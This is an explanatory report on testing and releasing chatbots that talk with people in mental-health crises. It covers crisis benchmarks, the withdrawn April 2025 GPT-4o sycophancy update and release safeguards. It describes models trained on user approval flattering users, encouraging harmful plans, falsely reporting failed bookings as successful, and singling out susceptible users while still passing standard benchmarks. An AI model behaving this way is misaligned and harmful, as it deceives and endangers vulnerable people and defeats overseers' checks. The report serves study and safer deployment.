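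Setting the minimum standard of help takes more judgement. In *DistressBench*, each conversation has its own list of weighted criteria, about 10 on average, and a reply's score is the share of the total weight it earns. The best of 25 models, Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4% and the median model 71.4%, while replies that clinicians had written or revised scored 98.7%. With a pass mark of 80%, only the top three models would have passed. If a reply had to meet every criterion, Muse Spark 1.2 would have failed in 60% of conversations and the median model in 98%.

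### What recent tests found

The largest recent test suggests that the worst behaviour has become much rarer. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI systems behave, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. The 157 simulated users had suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania. Automated judges looked for 14 kinds of behaviour, which more than 30 clinical experts had helped to define. Half of these behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the rest are more exploratory.

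Transluce found almost no cases in which the newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide. These models also guided users towards human support more often than older models did. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2–36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce could test the older models only through the developers' programming interface (API), so these models may have behaved differently in the apps people used at the time.

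The main remaining weakness was that models could treat a crisis as a writing task. Recent models would still write fiction about suicide when details suggested the story was about the user, and they sometimes helped with farewell notes. Transluce's chief scientist told Axios' *Study* (2026) that models are poor at noticing the distress behind such requests. Digital Trends reports that Chinese models did worse overall and rarely directed users to human support.

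OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude, which Transluce used to make its simulated users more realistic. Both companies and Google DeepMind also let Transluce compare their apps with their APIs. Few outside evaluators have such access. In return, Transluce signed legal agreements with the companies. It has published a template of these agreements, along with the conversations and scoring rules, so other researchers can check the results.

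If the conversations were spread evenly, each model variant had about 650, or 4 with each simulated user. A variant with no failures in 650 independent conversations could still have a true failure rate as high as 0.5%. If failure depended mostly on the simulated user, that limit would be closer to 2%.

The *DistressBench* results, published in October 2026, sound much worse. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), in TIME, reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer people to resources. According to UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help*, the models recognised distress but offered no useful resources in about 35% of the test conversations.

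Rein and colleagues found a narrower problem. The models fully recognised the crisis, meeting every criterion for recognition, in about 68% of conversations. In 35.3% of those, they missed at least one action connected with resources, such as naming the specific service the clinician had in mind. The team then examined 200 of the conversations with a missed action. The chatbot had offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them, and in 82% it did so in its last reply. So when models fully recognised a crisis, they failed to mention any human help in roughly 2% of conversations, and left it out of the last reply in about 6%.

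A strict rule that fails a conversation for any missed action can produce a high failure rate from fairly good behaviour. Suppose a clinician lists three resource actions and a chatbot performs each one 87% of the time, independently. It will miss at least one action in about 34% of conversations.

The two tests also differ in what they compare.

| | Transluce | Rein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
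| Models | 77 variants, old and new | 25 models |
| Average length | about 20 messages | 1 to 5 user messages, usually 1 or 3 |
| What the score measures | how often each of 14 behaviours occurs | the share of specified actions that a reply performs |
| Main comparison | earlier models | what clinicians would want |

Newer models can therefore be far safer than GPT-4o and still give less complete help than a clinician would want. In *DistressBench*, the median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harm but only 46% of those for calming the situation and 70% of those for resources.

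### Simulated users and real services

Simulated users can be convincing. The clinicians who checked SIM-VAIL rated only 1% of its exchanges as clearly artificial. In the long-term study, reviewers judged that 87.9% of the simulated messages and 88.0% of the real ones fitted the given user's profile. However, these checks test only whether individual messages are plausible, not whether a real person would have continued the conversation in the same way or whether the test contains crises in realistic proportions. People who hide their distress, stop replying or return a week later in a worse state may be especially hard to simulate.

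A second gap is that evaluators mostly test models through the API, whereas the public uses an app with its own instructions, filters and crisis banners. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports large differences between the two in how chatbots respond to delusional users, and concludes that testing through the API alone is not enough. Transluce found that, apart from banners pointing to resources, the apps were not generally safer than the API. These findings are compatible because an app may behave differently from the API without being safer on average. An operator should test the exact product it intends to release, with its filters and banners switched on.

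Testing a support chatbot's individual replies misses what the service does outside the chat. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* describes tests of whole services, including two that schools provide. When testers simulated a psychiatric crisis on these two, a real person phoned the test account's guardian within 15 minutes. Two other apps disappeared from the app stores without notice during testing, leaving more than 3 million users without support.

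### When the test becomes the target

Once a crisis test is well known, developers may optimise for it. Rein and colleagues warn that training a model on their criteria would ruin the test's diagnostic value. They have published half the conversations and keep the other half private. This protects against a model that has memorised the published conversations, but not against one that has learned what earns a high score, because the same criteria apply to both halves.

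For example, longer replies scored higher, presumably in part because they have room to meet more criteria. Muse Spark 1.2's median reply was 747 words long, compared with 320 for the median model. Muse Spark 1.2 ranked first, but fell to seventh when the scores were adjusted for length. The adjustment may be too harsh, since a safety plan takes space, but someone in acute distress may not read 747 words.

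Disclaimers are an even easier target. Every conversation has a criterion for them, because the team's instructions for drafting the criteria included a fixed list of topics. The median model met only 8.3% of these criteria. A stock sentence that met the disclaimer criterion every time would do little to help anyone in a crisis, but if all criteria had equal weight, it would add about 9 percentage points to the median model's score, enough to rival the third-placed model.

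An adaptive simulated user, as in SIM-VAIL, is harder to prepare for than a fixed list of messages, but a developer could still learn the simulator's habits by training a chatbot against it. New cases, a different judge and occasional review by clinicians who have not seen the criteria would make this harder. Rein and colleagues report only weak evidence that their scores match clinicians' overall judgement of a reply, so even a higher score achieved without gaming the test might not mean better care.

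Nearly every crisis test rewards giving a helpline number, but the score can rise while fewer people call. Suppose 60 of every 100 people in crisis receive a number and 5% of those call it, for a total of 3 calls. A new version gives the number to all 100, but as a stock line at the end of a long reply, and only 2% call. The test score rises from 60% to 100%, while calls fall from 3 to 2. The number can also be for the wrong country. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues ran their tests outside the United States and commonly received American contact details. They also saw replies that suggested professional help and then gave dangerous instructions. A test that only looked for a referral would pass those replies.

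There is little evidence on whether referrals help. According to UA.News, a representative of Crisis Text Line, a text-message crisis service, said that some people have reached it after learning about it from a chatbot, but that it is still unclear how a chatbot should hand a person over to a human or how effective such recommendations are. None of the tests described here followed real people to see whether they contacted anyone or felt better afterwards. The results therefore show only what a chatbot says in a simulated crisis, and a higher referral rate could mean that more people are helped, the same number or fewer.

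## Checking user ratings and live data after release

After release, an operator gets a steady supply of ratings and usage data from real users instead of simulated ones. These data are plentiful and easy to collect, so operators may be tempted to use them both to train the next version and to evaluate it. OpenAI did both in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days.

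### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI refines its models with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data.

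Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (a tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty). The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's tests before the release gave little warning. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and in an A/B test, which gives a new version to some users and compares them with the rest, the small group that tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh a few testers' impressions against the favourable results. It released the update because users liked it, a decision it later described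 as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

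The expert testers applied a different standard from the one used in training, but the A/B test was not an independent check. Training rewarded thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI's A/B tests also count them, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If training raises approval without improving the replies, such a test will record the increase as a success.

OpenAI said it would now let problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception block a release, even if the A/B results were good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes try new versions on volunteers first.

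### Heavy tail, dependence or a poor metric?

The case most clearly shows that user approval was a poor metric. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but OpenAI soon judged it worse than the old one.

This case is weaker evidence that the discrepancy between the metric and the goal depended on the goal. With only two versions to compare, the worse one can get the higher rating by chance, even if the metric's errors are independent of quality. OpenAI's explanation that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses is better evidence. When someone is about to do something rash, an agreeable reply can earn a high rating for the same reason that it does harm. The discrepancy is then large where the goal is low, as below-baseline harm requires. But OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither post reports a test that removed only the thumbs-up signal.

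We can't tell from this case whether harm has a heavy tail. People noticed the change in ordinary conversations within two days, so the model's common behaviour had shifted. A few of those conversations may have ended very badly, but OpenAI published no count. OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4o in rare instances failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, but it was describing the model in general, not the April update.

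The problem was also easy to catch because it was widespread. If an update had made the model sycophantic only towards people in crisis, most users would have seen nothing to report.

### Training on simulated approval

Some months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had shown in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model can learn to behave in this selective way. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and had other language models play its users and rate its replies. Training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The updated model then talked to more simulated users, and the cycle continued until approval stopped rising.

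The four settings were therapy-like conversations, advice about a risky decision, political questions, and a booking service whose booking tool failed. When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. For example, it encouraged users' harmful plans and told users that failed bookings had succeeded.

Not all real users are this susceptible, so Williams and colleagues then varied the share of susceptible users in the therapy setting. Only these users approved when the chatbot encouraged something harmful. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions suggested independence. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encouraged them to behave harmfully, while treating everyone else properly. The result did not depend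 on telling the chatbot that these users were gullible.

The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, probably because the benchmark questions did not contain the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues had more success using a second language model to judge replies to the kinds of users seen in training. This second model recognised open encouragement of harm but was less reliable when the manipulation was subtle.

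They tried two remedies:

- **Adding safety data.** Even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour hardly decreased. The benchmark scores improved, however, which could falsely reassure an evaluator.
- **Filtering the training data.** A second model removed conversations that it judged harmful. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was consistently the best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

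The filter removed many of the most obvious cases, but in some settings the remaining borderline cases were enough to teach the behaviour. Training a chatbot against its own failure detector has the same problem.

The experiments used simulated users and conversations of only one or two turns. They show that this kind of training can produce targeted harm, but they don't measure how often it does so in real products. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour when trained this way. Williams and colleagues cite a study from about the same time, by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on real people's ratings learned to mislead the raters about factual and programming questions. The GPT-4o update later suggested that training on thumbs-up ratings can make a live product more sycophantic, but nothing OpenAI published about it shows that the model singled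 out susceptible users.

### Checking each group separately

A metric can match the goal on average and still be misleading for one group. The table shows an invented example in which a new version resembles the one Williams and colleagues trained.

| Users | Share of users | Change in rating | Change in long-term benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | 2% | +0.30 | −0.50 |
| Everyone else | 98% | +0.01 | +0.02 |
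| All users | 100% | +0.016 | +0.010 |

Overall, both the rating and the long-term benefit go up. Breaking the ratings down by group doesn't reveal the harm either, because the susceptible users appear to be the most satisfied. The operator needs a second measure for each group that doesn't depend on approval.

Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, proposes a check by segment for A/B tests that use an early metric in place of a long-term outcome. It scores the metric on past tests with

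R = 0.6C + 0.2D + 0.2(1 − F).

Here C is the correlation between the metric's effects and the long-term effects, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. D is the share of tests in which the two effects have the same sign. F is the share of segments that are "fragile", meaning that the metric moves in the opposite direction from the long-term outcome for all users.

This definition would miss the harm in the table, because the susceptible users' ratings and the long-term benefit for all users both rise, so their segment does not count as fragile. Amudala chose this comparison to check whether each segment's early signal supports the overall release decision. An operator has to compare a group's ratings with that group's own long-term outcome to find out whether it approves of a version that leaves it worse off.

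Amudala tested the method on 80 simulated A/B tests, 50 from an advertising data set and 30 from a video service. Early engagement metrics led to the right decision 98.4% of the time, averaged over the two data sets. But the long-term effect was positive in 79 of the 80 tests, so releasing everything would have done exactly as well. These tests can't show whether the method would stop a harmful release.

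The share of fragile segments was 13% for advertising and 68% for video. Amudala suggests tolerating a share below 70% if the metric usually gets the overall direction right. That might be acceptable for video recommendations, but in a support service one of the fragile segments could contain nearly everyone in crisis.

The operator must also choose the segments in advance. Age, language and conversation length are easy to record, but the operator has no record of which users are susceptible to flattery. Small segments are also noisy. If a new version makes no difference to any of 20 segments, about half will still show a slight fall by chance. A fall in one segment is therefore a reason to draw a fresh sample from it and have clinicians read the conversations without seeing the ratings.

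### When safeguards weaken in long conversations

Developers should also check whether safeguards weaken as conversations get longer. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that violates its safety training. OpenAI also said that the classifiers meant to block harmful content sometimes underestimated its severity.

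An average failure rate from live data can hide a much higher rate in a small share of conversations. Suppose a chatbot fails seriously in 1 of every 100,000 short conversations and 50 of every 100,000 long ones, and 1% of conversations are long. The overall rate is about 1.5 per 100,000, which looks only slightly worse than the rate for short conversations, even though about a third of the serious failures occur in long ones.

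OpenAI has since reported several improvements. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that OpenAI would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. According to The Decoder, OpenAI claims that the model updated in October 2025 was over 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations. More recently, OpenAI tested summaries that give the model safety-relevant context, to help it recognise risks that emerge over time. The company says that performance in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39%. These are all OpenAI's own results, and the 95% figure doesn't show what happened in the other 5% of cases.

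Reminders to take a break are another safeguard for long sessions. OpenAI said in October 2026 that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The average is a poor guide to how that small group uses it. In nearly half of the teenagers' conversations where a reminder appeared, the user took a break or left within five minutes. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many would have stopped anyway.

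Testers for Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions split across several chats. An operator should therefore measure a person's total use across chats as well as the length of each chat.

### Alerts to a trusted contact

Some safeguards are meant to involve another person, such as Trusted Contact, described earlier, which OpenAI introduced in May 2026. The person a user names has a week to accept. If automated monitoring finds signs of a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation. OpenAI staff review each case and aim to finish within an hour. The notification gives only the general reason for concern, without any of the conversation.

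The feature can help only people who have set it up. An NPR reporter and her editor, who had both used or checked ChatGPT, had never received a notice about it. A colleague who opened a new account saw no mention of it. In voice mode, the chatbot at first suggested that the user was thinking of a different app. OpenAI said the feature was not yet available in voice mode, and that ChatGPT may suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no figures.

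Low enrolment limits how many people the system can help, however well the rest of it works. Suppose 10% of people at risk have named a contact, the system detects 80% of their crises, reviewers send 90% of those alerts in time, and half of the contacts respond in a way that helps. Then 3.6% of the people at risk benefit. Perfect detection would raise this to 4.5%, whereas doubling enrolment would raise it to 7.2%.

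Suicide-prevention specialists told NPR that the feature could help some people, ideally if they set it up before an emergency. One pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, and may not want to name anyone. She also wanted to see research on the feature's effects before concluding that it saves lives.

### Alerts to parents

ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, can alert parents who have linked their account to their child's. In the test described earlier, more than a dozen new linked accounts produced no alerts. Common Sense Media also ran a broader set of crisis prompts over several weeks, which produced four alerts.

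| Test account | Prompts | Prompts that warranted crisis resources | Alerts | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | 990 | 541 | 2 | 3 hours and 3 days after the first crisis-level message |
| After the launch | 450 | 251 | 2 | Within an hour of testing on those topics |

Common Sense Media concludes that alerts seem to depend on an account's history of sensitive conversations and not on how serious any one message is. This is possible, but the accounts differed in other ways too. Those that produced alerts were paid, while the new ones were free, and some of the new ones had been linked for less than the roughly three hours that OpenAI says alerts need. A clearer test would use accounts of the same type, wait a day after linking them, and vary only their history.

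OpenAI objects that much of the testing may have ended before alerts became active. According to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, the company also said a technical issue may have delayed messages. Even if OpenAI is right about the delay, a parent who linked an account during a crisis would need to know about it. OpenAI has since added the requirement to a help page.

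The two sides also disagree about helplines. Psychiatrists had judged that 201 of Common Sense Media's prompts warranted a crisis resource. The share of replies to these prompts that named a helpline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% afterwards, and from 88% to 77% for prompts about suicide and self-harm. The share that offered any resource fell only from 77% to 74%, which could easily be chance. More replies encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult. The underlying model may have changed between the two rounds of testing, so the new teen settings may not have caused these changes.

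OpenAI says its aggregate data show more helpline information reaching users under 18 over the period, according to The News International's *ChatGPT faces new teen safety warning*. Both claims could be true, because the number of helplines shown can rise when more teenagers use the service or when the chatbot offers helplines to people who don't need them. In the test, ChatGPT gave crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), none of which warranted them. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to publish the share of real crisis conversations in which a helpline appeared.

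Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT interrupted a simulated psychotic episode to ask which of two responses the user preferred. It also asked for an app-store rating an hour into a conversation about disordered eating. Common Sense Media does not show that OpenAI trains on such answers, but an operator that did would be optimising for people's preferences when those preferences may be least reliable.

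Parental alerts may soon be a legal requirement as well. According to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026), ChatGPT failed tests tied to three requirements of California's Adam's Law, on crisis referrals, parental alerts and age checks. The law takes effect in July 2027. Common Sense Media sponsored it and OpenAI endorsed it.

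### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Ratings come from people who are still using the chatbot. If a person in crisis stops using it, the operator's records look much the same whether that person recovered, lost interest or died. People close to the user may not have the missing information either. NPR reported on a young woman whose parents learned of her chatbot conversations only months after her death, and whose therapist had not known that she was suicidal.

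Early measurements can sometimes substitute for later ones. Amudala cites a study of 200 A/B tests at Netflix in which predictions from 14 days of data were consistent with 63-day outcomes 95% of the time. But the precision for launch decisions was 79%, so about a fifth of the launches that the early data supported were mistakes. A mental-health service has much less data for such predictions because it seldom observes the later outcome. It could ask users in advance for permission to contact them after one and three months, though those in the worst state may be the least likely to reply.

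Some evidence comes from lawsuits in which families claim that AI companies' chatbots led their relatives to suicide or supported them in it. The parents of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old after whom the California law is named, allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a court had combined some of these cases into one proceeding in California, and asked people to reserve judgement, saying that initial filings often leave out relevant facts.

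An operator can review an incident without waiting for a verdict. It may never be certain whether a chatbot caused a death, but reviewers can establish what it replied, which safeguards failed to trigger, and whether the current version would do the same. They should also search for similar conversations, since the fault may be common even if only one case was reported.

### When to withdraw a version

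An operator can more easily withdraw a version promptly if it has decided beforehand what would justify doing so. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day. At the failure rates in the opening example, the operator should expect 10 serious failures a day from version A and 40 from version B. If it withdrew any version with 20 or more serious failures in a day, it would almost certainly withdraw B on the first day, and it would withdraw A by mistake about once in 290 days.

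This assumes that the operator finds every failure. If it finds only a tenth, it should expect to see 1 a day from A and 4 a day from B. A threshold of 5 gives a similar rate of false alarms, but B reaches it on only 37% of days. B would stay in use for 2.7 days on average and cause about 108 serious failures. Finding more failures can therefore matter as much as choosing the threshold.

Withdrawing a sound version by mistake does little harm by comparison. B's ordinary benefit is 0.05 units per conversation higher than A's, so a day without B loses 50,000 units, which equals the harm from one serious failure in the example. Going back to A for a day is worthwhile if it prevents more than one serious failure.

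Releasing a version to a few users first limits the damage but provides little information about rare failures. With 1% of traffic for a week, B would handle 70,000 conversations and cause about 3 serious failures, instead of 280 with all the traffic. But A would cause about 1, and these counts are too small to tell the two apart reliably. A small release is better for detecting a change in common behaviour, if someone looks at more than the ratings.

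### A release procedure

The following order puts the cheapest ways of stopping a bad version first. The limits themselves depend on the service.

1. Before training, define a serious failure, set the highest acceptable rate, and choose the tests that will decide the release. Keep those tests out of the training. If the main evidence for a version is a rise in the same ratings that it was trained to increase, do not release it.
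2. Remove crisis conversations from any data on user preferences, and don't ask for ratings during a crisis. Because filters miss cases, have clinicians compare crisis replies from before and after training. Stop if the new replies are more agreeable but less safe.
3. Test the complete product in simulated crises, including very long conversations and repeated sessions. Stop if serious failures exceed the limit, overall or in long conversations, or if the test is too small to show that they don't. Higher ratings cannot make up for this.
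4. Compare the old and new versions in each important group, using a measure other than approval. Stop if a group does worse and a fresh sample confirms it, even if the average has improved.
5. Ask clinicians and experienced testers to use the version freely. If one of them has a serious concern, stop until someone has turned it into a test and the version has passed. For GPT-4o, this would have meant testing for sycophancy before 24 April.
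6. Stage crises on ordinary accounts to check helplines, alerts and human review from start to finish. Stop if an alert that the operator has promised fails to arrive within the promised time.
7. Release the version to a small share of users, keep the previous one ready, and give a named person the authority to switch back. Withdraw the new version if failures reach the agreed number, if reviewers can reproduce a serious failure that the old version avoids, or if monitoring stops working.
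8. After full release, continue to review incidents, complaints and follow-up reports. If late evidence suggests that the version contributed to grave harm, return to the previous version during the investigation, unless that version has the same fault. In that case, restrict the service or suspend it.
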